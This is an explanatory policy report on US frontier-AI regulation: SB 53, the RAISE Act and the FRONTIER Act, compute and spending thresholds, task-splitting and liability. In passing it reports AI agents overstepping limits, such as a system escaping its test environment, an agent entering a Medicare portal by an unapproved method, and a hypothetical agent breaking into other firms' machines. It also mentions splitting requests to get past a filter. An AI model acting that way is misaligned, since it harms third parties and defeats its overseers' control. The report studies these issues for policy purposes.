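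Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the list of leading companies and their spending to change far more slowly than the models do, so legislators without technical training could keep track of both. A high threshold would also spare start-ups and let the government focus its few AI experts on a handful of companies.

Their other main argument is that some dangers don't come from any single model. A developer might guard a powerful algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. In one of their examples, a developer's most capable agent lacks sensitive knowledge about biological weapons, but a much weaker model at the same company has it. Both models could pass under a rule that assesses each one separately.

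An entity-based rule also avoids the need to define a "new" model. Developers constantly fine-tune, combine and re-scaffold existing models, and a law that requires a report on each new model must specify which of these changes count. Ball and Ramakrishnan instead propose that large developers report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous propensity they have found, and report big decisions between those reports.

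A company could try to escape regulation by dividing its research among subsidiaries that each spend less than $1 billion. Courts and regulators already have ways of treating related companies as one, such as the common-control tests in banking. Ball and Ramakrishnan think these would work especially well here because so few companies are at the frontier that a sham would be obvious.

The objection about small firms is harder to answer. A start-up that spent $30 million a year turning an open-weight model into an agent that breaks into networks would reach only 3% of the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous capabilities may spread to many such firms, and say "we do not have any very good answer" to the risks behind the frontier. If only a few firms were involved, a second entity-based law might cover them. Otherwise, governments might consider strict limits on who can use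 or possess powerful models, but these would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure.

They reply that the most advanced developers would still pose distinctive risks in such a world and need their own rules. That is a good reason for an entity-based law, but the law would still not cover the start-up's agent.

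### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, sorts developers into two tiers. A company that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer". It has to publish a report when it releases such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A frontier developer that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year counts as "large" and must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The law mostly makes developers disclose their safety plans and keep to them, and unlike SB 1047, it doesn't forbid releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

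New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, resembles SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has since enacted SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

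Revenue is a cruder test than Ball and Ramakrishnan's because it measures sales, and the risk in Case C comes from what a company builds and tests. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but has no product yet would be in SB 53's lower tier, however capable its models are.

### The FRONTIER Act's two spending tiers

The FRONTIER Act uses both revenue and spending to determine whom it covers. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors from both parties. Cosponsor Scott Franklin said that "tying coverage to substantial AI research and development investments" would spare smaller innovators unnecessary red tape, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Erin Houchin, another cosponsor, noted that an advanced AI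 system had broken out of its developer's test environment that same week. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives the bill's number as H.R. 9925.

The bill, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, uses the same compute threshold as SB 53 for its lowest tier and adds two higher tiers.

| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
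| Lowest tier | Trained, or began training, a model above 10²⁶ operations | The same |
| Higher tiers | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | "Large": revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. "Very large": revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years |
| Added duties in the higher tiers | Publish and follow a safety framework | The same, plus registration and a yearly audit. Very large developers must also hire a licensed verifier |
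| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it happened |
| Maximum civil penalty for breaking the reporting rules | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $1 million per violation per day, in any tier |

The bill's spending threshold for a "large" company is $1 billion over three years, an average of about $333 million a year, which is a third of Ball and Ramakrishnan's figure. The company must also pass the revenue test. A laboratory that spent $5 billion over three years and earned $40 million would remain in the lowest tier, with no duty to write a safety framework or hire an auditor. Its report on a new model would have to include any risk assessment done under its framework, but it might not have a framework. Dropping the revenue test from the "large" tier would solve this and would hardly affect ordinary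 start-ups, because few of them spend $1 billion.

The bill counts the spending and revenue of a developer's affiliates along with the developer's own, which should prevent the evasion that Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss. However, it defines an affiliate as a company connected to another "through an intermediary". Read literally, that includes a subsidiary of a subsidiary but not a subsidiary that the developer owns directly. This is probably a drafting mistake, and a court might not apply the definition literally, but Congress could easily correct it.

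The compute threshold causes a larger problem. A company's size determines how heavy its duties are, but most of those duties apply only to its "frontier models", those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In the mixed design that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe, training one such model would instead bring all of a company's risky activities under the law. Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 were below 10²⁶, so even if it were a "very large" developer, the bill would not require reports on those models, or on a break-in by one of them.

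A developer must also publish a new report when it makes a "substantial modification", such as adding a feature or releasing a model's weights. The change counts only if it "necessitates" a new assessment of catastrophic risk, which makes the test nearly circular. The bill leaves the criteria to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write them. Giving a model unrestricted internet access could count if its developer did it. If the retailer in Case B did the same with an agent it had bought, it would not have to publish a report, because the duty applies only to developers.

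### Catastrophic risk and reportable incidents

The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model helps create a weapon, evades control, or commits a cyberattack or one of the listed crimes without meaningful human oversight. An agent that caused thirty separate outages costing $50 million each would do $1.5 billion in damage without meeting the definition, unless a court treated the outages as one incident.

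Developers would have to report some events that fall far short of this. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act drops that condition. None of the known break-ins of 2026 injured anyone, so SB 53 would have required a developer to report one only if it met another part of the definition, such as the clause on deceiving the developer. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Hugging Face intrusion would very likely have counted as a loss of control if the model was above the compute line.

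The bill doesn't define "loss of control", though. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was working on its assigned task, using a method nobody had approved, and OpenAI could argue that its staff were still able to stop it. The same doubt applies to Case B.

If the Medicare breach did count, a developer that took as long to tell the Under Secretary as OpenAI took to tell Australia would be about three weeks late, and at $1 million a day the penalty could exceed $20 million. The bill requires a report only to the Under Secretary and, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, to a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. It doesn't require the developer to tell the organisation its agent broke into.

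Large developers would also have to send the Under Secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. This part of the bill fits Case C best because it applies before anything goes wrong, even if the developer never releases the model.

### Independent verifiers

The yearly audit checks whether a large developer has followed its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily. For very large developers, the bill therefore adds an independent verification organisation to judge whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough.

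The verifier would need a licence from the Under Secretary and would have to show its independence from the AI industry. It could demand unredacted records and interview staff, and would report at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it was responding to any recommendations, and the verifier would have another seven to give an opinion on whether the response was adequate. Both the Under Secretary and the Attorney General could read the unredacted report. Such access would have helped with METR's study of Anthropic, in which the company withheld much of the best evidence from publication.

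Under the bill, precautions are good enough if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $40 billion in benefits, with a 2% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $20 billion, so the model passes. At a 5% chance, the expected loss is $50 billion and the model fails, but it would pass if the expected benefits were $80 billion. The bill therefore allows a more useful model to be more dangerous, even though the people harmed by a disaster may not be the ones who benefit from the model. The verifier would also have to assign a dollar value to deaths and estimate the probability of something that has never happened, and two honest verifiers could easily disagree by a factor of ten.

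The developer would choose its verifier, so a lenient one might attract more business. To counter this, the Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only over death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct.

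The bill is less clear about what happens when a developer rejects the verifier's advice. It penalises a developer for not responding, but doesn't expressly penalise it for responding that it will do nothing. The Under Secretary's rules might fill this gap. If they don't, the government would know that the safeguards were inadequate but might have no power to act until the risk became imminent.

### Emergency orders

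If the risk is imminent, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model. This power would apply to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue or spending. The bill thus uses three triggers: developers are covered based on compute, larger ones also face audits and verification, and officials can stop the work if they find danger.

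The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement. The developer would normally get advance notice and a chance to fix the problem, but not if the Secretary decided there was no time. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide the case within 30 days of the request. The provisional order would expire after 45 days at most. To continue the restrictions, the Secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings. That order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on new findings. Except for constitutional claims, no court could review the provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one.

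That is a lot of power to exercise without a judge, and the definition of "imminent" does little to limit it. An imminent catastrophic risk is "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk only has to be foreseeable and material. A model that exists today and might help someone build a weapon in five years arguably poses a present risk. A court would probably give "imminent" some of its ordinary meaning, but the provisional order might expire before it ruled. Congress could avoid the dispute by requiring that the harm itself be likely within a stated period.

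An order is based on the danger of the model, and breaking one could cost $10 million a day. Someone who broke an order "willfully" could also go to prison for up to ten years, so the harshest penalty in the bill depends on the person's intent.

An order would also cover modified copies of the model and, by default, later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew of the order and acted together with them. It would not bind an unaffiliated person who had already downloaded the weights and was working alone. For an open-weight model, an emergency order would therefore come too late unless the Secretary issued it before release.

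One clause makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could not, for instance, avoid the hearings and deadlines by using export controls to withdraw a model on that ground. But the clause covers only actions based at least substantially on that ground. If an official cited competition with China instead, the developer would have to persuade a court that the stated reason was a pretext.

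### Thresholds that officials can only raise

The Under Secretary would review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years and could raise but not lower them. Yet the bill also requires each threshold to be at the level that best separates developers who pose catastrophic risks from those who don't, "taking into account advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Those advances let developers reach the same capability with less compute and money, which is mostly a reason to lower the thresholds. If the Under Secretary concluded that models trained with 3×10²⁵ operations had become dangerous, only Congress could bring them under the law. An emergency order could not cover them, because it can apply only to a frontier model.

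A one-way rule prevents an agency from extending its own authority to thousands of small companies, and it assures investors that a business below the threshold will stay there unless it grows or Congress acts. It also saves money if the thresholds turn out to be too low. But it can't correct a threshold that covers too few models, and Anthropic's disclosure suggests that 10²⁶ already does. The EU's approach is safer because the Commission can move its threshold in either direction and designate individual models below it. Congress could let an agency designate such models only if they had failed a specific test for hacking or biological weapons, which would still protect most small developers.

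### What the states would lose

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill's lead Democratic sponsor, names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law this clause targets.

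The argument for a single standard is stronger for these laws than for most. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that states with the same compute threshold could count training compute differently, so that a model would be covered in one state but not another. Developers would then have to keep several sets of calculations for a single training run, which would not make the model any safer.

But the ban on state laws protects anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, while the federal duties that would replace those laws apply only to developers who have passed, or set out to pass, 10²⁶ operations. Suppose a start-up trains a small model that can design pathogens. California could not require the start-up to disclose its safety tests or report the theft of the model, and the FRONTIER Act would not require it either. Limiting the ban to developers that the Act covers would let states deal with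 the dangerous small models that Newsom worried about in his veto.

States could still enforce general laws, protect children and regulate how businesses and individuals use AI. For example, they could require the retailer in Case B to restrict its agent's access to other firms' machines. The clause also appears to allow some rules on developers. A duty to be able to shut a model down is not a duty to disclose information, undergo audits or report incidents, so a state might be able to revive that part of SB 1047, though developers would certainly challenge it in court.

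This is still a much smaller ban than the White House proposed in March 2026, when it recommended that Congress stop states from regulating AI development at all. It is also narrower than the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan, the bill's sponsors, released in June. That draft would have overridden state laws for three years. A safety group complained that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The sponsors collected comments for seven weeks and narrowed the clause. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the draft, endorsed the new bill, according to Capitol Releases. However, the July text has no expiry date, so its narrower limits on state authority would be permanent.

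### Prospects in Congress

Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On 16 September, Representatives Lori Trahan and Don Beyer led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). McDaniel found lawmakers more willing than before to regulate AI development, but warned that regulation might not come quickly (*Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, 2026).

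*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) notes that Democrats are set to control both chambers of Congress from January after the November midterm elections, and that a federal standard and tougher oversight are among the possible results. But President Trump could veto a bill, and his administration wants to keep regulation light. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects this to favour modest legislation over the heavier rules that some new members want.

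The FRONTIER Act probably has a better chance of surviving a veto than a revived SB 1047 would, because it relies mainly on disclosure and already has Republican sponsors. It had not become law by early December 2026. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, and the state laws it was meant to displace will remain law.

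## Splitting tasks and using models below the threshold

The compute thresholds in SB 1047, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act apply to one model at a time. In Case D, the attack on a water utility's pumps, one person splits the work into forty requests and sends them to several companies' agents. If every model used is below the threshold, the project triggers no duty under a capability-based rule. Intent-based rules cover the person, but no single request reveals the purpose.

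Splitting a project into smaller tasks and using weaker models each undermine both intent-based and capability-based triggers. Splitting hides the project's purpose and may make each task easy enough for a weaker model. Weaker models fall below the capability threshold, and if a person runs them on their own computer, no provider has a record that might reveal the purpose. Goemans and colleagues point out that more run-time compute and better scaffolds can also make up for some of a weaker model's lack of capability.

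### Evasion and ordinary delegation

Agents often split large tasks among sub-agents, which may be copies of the same model or cheaper ones, to save time and money, so splitting work isn't suspicious in itself. Suppose the retailer's agent in Case B divides the job of cutting the cloud bill among five sub-agents. One looks for machines with spare capacity, another arranges access to them and a third moves the workload. None of their instructions mentions a break-in, and the employee neither asked for the split nor knew about it.

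The logs of this divided version of Case B might look much like those of Case D, but the person in Case D split the project to hide it. A ban on all splitting would cover a large share of ordinary agents. Legislators therefore need either a test of purpose or a rule that adds up the parts regardless of purpose, and banking law has both.

### Structuring and adding up deposits

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. Someone can avoid a report by making two smaller deposits, which lawyers call structuring, and Congress made this a crime in 1986. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* applies when a person splits a transaction, at one bank or several, "for the purpose of evading" the report. It also covers attempts and people who help. The maximum sentence is normally five years in prison.

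The ban can catch people who are not hiding another crime. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a gambler who owed a casino $160,000 bought cashier's cheques from different banks, each for less than $10,000. The government did not claim the cash came from crime. The Supreme Court pointed out that a business owner might deposit $9,500 twice a week to reduce the risk of a tax audit, and that other people split deposits because they fear burglars. It called structuring "not inevitably nefarious" and required prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew it was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sample Instruction* (2004), so intending to avoid a report is now enough.

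A separate regulation applies regardless of purpose. Under the eCFR's *Aggregation*, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in a business day. The Treasury bureau FinCEN considered a customer who gave $7,000 to each of two agents of one money-transfer company. Neither agent knew about the other payment, but the company knew about both. FinCEN said the company had to file a report, according to the Civic Research Institute's *Money Laundering, Terrorism & Financial Institutions*.

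This closely resembles the divided version of Case B. If one provider runs all five sub-agents, it can add up their work even though no sub-agent has access to the whole task. Nobody has to prove a bad purpose. A legislature would have to decide whether a provider "knows" what is in a log that none of its staff has read. Under FinCEN's guidance, a bank knows about an $11,000 total if it is aware that the same person deposited $5,000 and then $6,000.

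Case D is more like the gambler's trip around the banks. An aggregation rule that depends on what one company knows would miss it. A structuring ban could cover it, because the ban depends on the customer's purpose and applies across institutions. But the law would first have to create a requirement to evade, such as a duty on AI providers to review or report certain projects, and investigators would still have to find the forty requests.

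Requests are much harder to add up than dollars. A bank can apply its rule by adding two payments of $7,000 to get $14,000, whoever brings them in. An AI provider would have to judge what somebody could build from the combined answers, and forty questions about pump controllers could amount to an attack or to a maintenance manual.

An AI structuring ban could also catch people like the business owner. A security tester whose lawful work keeps setting off an over-cautious filter might split a request to get past it. Wording like today's banking statute would make this a crime because the purpose was to evade a safeguard. Legislators could protect the tester by requiring proof that the defendant meant to cause or assist serious harm. The ban would then add less to the existing law of attempt, though it could still apply at an earlier stage.

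### Conspiracy

Conspiracy law deals with people who divide a crime among themselves. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Conspiracy Law* explains that the offence is an agreement between two or more people to do something prohibited, although some statutes also require one of them to take a concrete step. Prosecutors can therefore act before the planned crime happens. Each member is also liable for foreseeable crimes that the others commit to advance the plan.

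Case D involves only one person, and in the Congressional Research Service's words, "There are no one-man conspiracies." Even an undercover officer who pretends to agree does not count as the second person. The case for counting an AI agent is weaker still, because it isn't a legal person and, in Case D, doesn't know the plan. The AI companies aren't conspirators either. The Supreme Court has compared such cases to a wheel, whose spokes need a rim (a common agreement) as well as a shared hub. The companies share a customer but have no agreement with one another.

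If two people had planned the attack together, conspiracy law would fit well, and their divided requests would be evidence of the agreement. Treating a lone person differently is awkward, since courts punish conspiracy partly because a group can achieve more complex ends than one criminal can. One person with enough agents gains some of that advantage without accomplices who might talk to the police. Courts also reason that companions make one another less likely to back out, but that doesn't apply to someone working alone.

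In the divided version of Case B, no two people agreed to anything unlawful. The sub-agents may have exchanged plans, but that is not an agreement between persons.

### The innocent agent

A legal doctrine also covers people who commit crimes through helpers who don't know what they are doing. Lawyers call such a helper an "innocent agent", using "agent" in the older sense of someone who acts for another. The federal version applies to anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a crime if they did it themselves. Only one party has to be guilty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Accomplices, Aiding and Abetting, and the Like* (2020). In an opinion published by FindLaw, a man convicted of a drug offence argued that his courier hadn't known what she was carrying. The court rejected the argument because the prosecution had to prove his state of mind, not hers.

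This doctrine fits Case D best. The official note in the U.S. Code (2011) refers to an "innocent agent or instrumentality", so it should make no difference that the helpers are software. The person who planned the attack is guilty of the whole crime, no matter how many tasks it was split into. Splitting wouldn't protect human helpers who knowingly took part either. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2014 Supreme Court decision on the old common-law rule that when several people each perform one part of a crime, all of them are principals in the whole crime.

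So Case D already involves a serious crime, and the difficulty is discovering it in time. The innocent-agent doctrine doesn't help with that, because it requires a completed offence. Before the pumps fail, prosecutors would have to charge an attempt or some lesser crime committed in preparation.

The doctrine might still make a new AI structuring offence less necessary. In a 1986 case about currency reports, the federal appeals judge Irving Kaufman concluded that an account executive at Merrill Lynch could be criminally liable for causing the firm not to file the reports, even though filing was another department's job and the executive had no legal duty to do it. By the same reasoning, if a statute made it a crime for AI providers not to report certain projects, a customer who deliberately caused a provider not to report one might also be guilty.

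In the divided version of Case B, nobody could be convicted under the doctrine, because the sub-agents are not legal persons and the employee did not willfully cause a break-in. Of the rules borrowed from other fields, only aggregation covers this case, because it doesn't require anyone to have had a bad purpose.

### Counting several models as one

Ball and Ramakrishnan note that powerful AI systems now combine several models with other software. The simplest way for a law to treat such a system as a single model would be to add up the training compute, but this works badly. Five models trained with 3×10²⁵ operations each would total 1.5×10²⁶, which is above the American threshold, even if four of them only translate text or transcribe speech. It is also unclear whether a hundred copies of one model should count once or a hundred times.

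Testing the whole system would come closer to measuring the danger. Goemans and colleagues describe developers shifting from asking what a model can do to asking what someone with given resources could get out of it in a given time. Such a test could include other models that anyone can download. But Case D has no assembled system to test, because the person combines the answers by hand.

Developers may also split a system into smaller models. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that companies may have an incentive to keep their models just below a compute threshold. A ban on doing this to evade the law would be hard to enforce, since a developer can usually say that it trained a smaller model because smaller models are cheaper to run. A rule that counts models together whenever a developer designs them to work as a unit, whatever its reasons, would be easier to enforce. Some cases would still be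 hard, such as Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of a large model that discovers a better design for a smaller one, which then stays below the threshold.

### Counting compute at run time

Legislators could also count the compute a model uses while it works. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that counting all of it would make a threshold too broad to separate more capable models from less capable ones. Suppose a chatbot with 10¹¹ active parameters writes 10¹² tokens a day across all its customers. At two operations per parameter per token, it uses 2×10²³ operations a day. It would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ after 50 days through use alone.

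A compute limit for each project would make more sense. At 10²¹ operations, for example, it would flag jobs in which this chatbot wrote about five billion tokens or more. Some of those jobs would be lawful, such as translating a national archive, so crossing the limit could justify a closer look but not a refusal. People could divide a project to stay under the limit, so it would need a rule for adding the parts together. The limit would also miss Case D, where forty short requests use very little compute.

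### Judging accounts over time

The nearest equivalent to the banking rule would require providers to consider each customer's requests over weeks or months. This could work in the divided version of Case B, where one account controls all the sub-agents. It could also help in Case D if the person had sent many of the requests to the same company.

If a provider reviewed accounts for signs of a planned attack, most of those it flagged would probably belong to innocent customers. Suppose a million accounts ask about industrial equipment, and ten belong to people planning an attack. A review that catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else would flag nine attackers and about 1,000 innocent customers, so fewer than one flagged account in a hundred would belong to an attacker. A provider could reasonably have a trained employee look at those accounts, but it would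 be wrong to ban them all or report them all to the police.

The loss of privacy is greater than in banking. A bank can apply its rule with a customer's identity and a total, while an AI provider would have to keep and analyse conversations that may include medical questions or a company's legal strategy. To catch Case D reliably, providers would also have to share records and establish which accounts belonged to the same person, which would largely end anonymous use. A business might have split its work among providers so that none of them could learn its trade secrets.

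Strict review might also drive lawful customers to models they can run themselves. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists private hosting, with no data going back to the developer, among the benefits of open-weight models. Pooling records seems easiest to justify when it is limited to a few catastrophic harms and to accounts that a person has already reviewed.

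### How far open-weight models trail

This account-level review can't cover models that people download, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures the gap by finding the date when a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a general index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* makes a similar comparison for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average gap in general ability for the first months of 2026.

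| Estimate | Open-weight models compared | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best overall | General | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | General | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The most capable since January | General | 4 months on average |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4–7 months |

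The gap depends partly on the day of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the figure grew by a day each day after that. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case open-weight models are further behind the companies' best work. But AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimated the open-weight models, and someone who combines several models or pays for more run-time compute may narrow the gap further. AISI's results cover only hacking, so legislators can't use them to estimate how long a threshold for biological weapons would stay effective.

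A threshold that binds only closed developers therefore delays the spread of any given level of ability by a few months, which can be valuable to defenders. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that an open-weight model had similarly strong skills. They work with Anthropic, which has an interest in the comparison because it sells closed models, but the estimates from Barry and AISI are consistent with their finding. Uren (2026) had already argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that it was too late to keep such abilities from malicious users. That argument underrates the value of defenders' head start,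 although a head start helps only if they fix the vulnerabilities they find.

Legislatures work more slowly than this. Suppose a law requires a review of its thresholds every two years, the minimum under the FRONTIER Act, and a closed model reaches a dangerous level just after a review. If an equally capable open-weight model follows three to seven months later, people could download it 17 to 21 months before the next review. A law could cover open-weight developers too, but like an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act, it would have to apply before release. An American law would also be hard to enforce against a developer in China, where Kimi and GLM come from.

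By then the person in Case D might not need several companies, because one downloaded model could do the work without leaving an account to review. The attacker would still have to use the combined results against the water utility. Requiring the utility to protect its pump controllers would therefore help regardless of how many models the attacker used or whether any of them was above a threshold.

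## Choosing between developer, deployer and user

A duty to protect pump controllers binds the water utility, the potential victim. Legislators can also bind the developer that trains the model, the deployer that puts it into service or the user who gives it tasks. This choice is separate from the choice of trigger. Suppose a law applies to any agent that can break into well-defended networks. It could require the developer to train the agent to stay out of other people's machines, the deployer to restrict which machines it can reach, or the user to approve each new connection. Legislators have the same options with a use-based trigger, and Texas's HB 1709 put duties on both developers and deployers. An entity-based trigger limits the options because the law normally binds the company whose size triggers it.

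### What each party knows, controls and can pay

In Case B, the retailer is the deployer and its employee is the user. The vendor that sold the agent may have trained its own model or built the agent on another company's.

| Party | Knows | Controls | Can pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the model behaves in tests and across many customers | Training, built-in safeguards, updates | Usually the most |
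| Deployer | Which passwords, systems and data the agent will have | Permissions, monitoring, approval steps | Anything from almost nothing to billions |
| User | What the task is for | The instructions, and sometimes approval of single steps | Usually little |

No party fully understands an agent's risks. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that a model's developer cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once someone combines the model with particular tools in a particular setting. The deployer knows the setting but usually has less technical expertise. In Case C one company is developer, deployer and user, so the choice between them matters little, although Anthropic's tests also depended on the firm that supplied the test environment.

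*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) explains why agents make the choice harder for courts. The law can generally allocate responsibility if the user closely controls what a system produces, or if the developer can foresee how the system will be used and what harm it might do. If someone has a chatbot draft a contract and the contract contains errors, a court will probably hold that person responsible. In Case B, the employee chose none of the steps, and the vendor didn't know which machines the agent would find.

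### Which precautions are worth their cost

The least-cost-avoider principle puts responsibility for an accident on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. With an agent, several parties may each be able to prevent part of the harm. Suppose a deployment has a 1% chance of causing a $1 million loss, for an expected harm of $10,000, and three precautions are available.

| Precaution | Cost | Expected harm before | Harm prevented | Expected harm after |
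|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer limits the agent's permissions | $500 | $10,000 | $5,000 (50%) | $5,000 |
| Developer fixes the model's behaviour | $2,000 | $5,000 | $3,000 (60%) | $2,000 |
| User reviews the agent's work | $4,000 | $2,000 | $600 (30%) | $1,400 |

The permission limit and the developer's fix each prevent more harm than they cost. The user's review costs more than the harm it prevents, even if the others do nothing, in which case it prevents 30% of $10,000, or $3,000. The total cost is $10,000 with no precautions, $4,500 with the limit and the fix ($2,500 for the precautions and $2,000 of remaining harm), and $7,900 with all three.

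If the law could bind only one party, the deployer would be the best choice here, but the developer's fix would still be worth having. A deployer liable for all the remaining harm would gain by paying the developer anything up to $3,000 for the fix. Two large companies could plausibly make such a bargain, but a shop that buys an agent on standard terms is much less likely to.

The developer's cost per deployment also depends on how many deployments share it. If $2,000 is one deployment's share of a $2 million project spread over 1,000 deployments, the share falls to $200 when there are 10,000. Deployers don't share the cost of setting permissions in this way, because each has to set its own.

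### A deployer with $50,000

Now suppose the deployer has only $50,000 to lose. The 1% chance of an accident then costs it $500 on average. If the permission limit halves that chance, it saves the deployer $250. The limit costs $500, so the deployer skips it, even though it would have prevented $5,000 of harm to other people on average. Adding the limit saves the deployer money only if it has more than $100,000 to lose.

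For this reason, it isn't enough to ask who could prevent the harm most cheaply. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (2026), looks for the cheapest "deterrable" cost avoider. Logue is concerned with consumers, who misjudge risks and whose health insurers don't charge them more for using dangerous AI products. A business with nothing to lose is hard to deter for a different reason, but the remedy is similarly to involve someone else.

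A regulator could require the limit and inspect for it. A legislature could make the developer liable for whatever the deployer can't pay, which would give the developer a reason to insist on the limit in its contracts. Or it could make insurance compulsory. An insurer that covered the full $1 million would charge $10,000 without the limit and $5,000 with it, ignoring the insurer's own costs, so the deployer would save $5,000 in premiums by spending $500 on the limit. This works only if the insurer checks for the limit, because a deployer that pays the same premium either way has no more reason to set it than before.

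Logue proposes that manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries regardless of fault, under a federal scheme close to compulsory insurance and modelled on workers' compensation. Logue would not extend this to losses from AI financial advice, because a market crash hits everyone at once and insurers cannot spread the risk. Break-ins by agents may resemble a market crash more than car accidents. If a flaw in a popular model made thousands of agents break into other firms' machines in the same week, the claims would arrive together, and insurers might refuse to cover such break-ins or cap what they pay.

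### Negligence and strict liability

Even after both worthwhile precautions, $2,000 of expected harm remains. The victim bears that loss under negligence law, because nobody was careless, while strict liability moves it to the developer or the deployer.

Most scholars who write about AI liability seem to prefer some form of strict liability. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives a qualified defence of negligence, partly because a developer earns only part of the benefit its model brings. Suppose a model brings $100 million in benefits, of which the developer earns $30 million, and causes $40 million in expected harm however careful the developer is. Under strict liability the developer would lose $10 million by releasing the model, so it wouldn't release it, even though society would be $60 million better off if it did. Leicht similarly objects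 that liability doesn't take into account the people a system has helped.

But under negligence, the people harmed by that model bear the losses while everyone else benefits. *Just Strict Liability* argues that this wrongs them, because "even reasonable actors can commit wrongs". It holds that people owe one another human care, and that someone who delegates that care to a machine should pay when the machine hurts somebody. Ramakrishnan cites two other supporters of strict liability, Gabriel Weil for advanced AI and Renee Henson for catastrophes caused by AI models.

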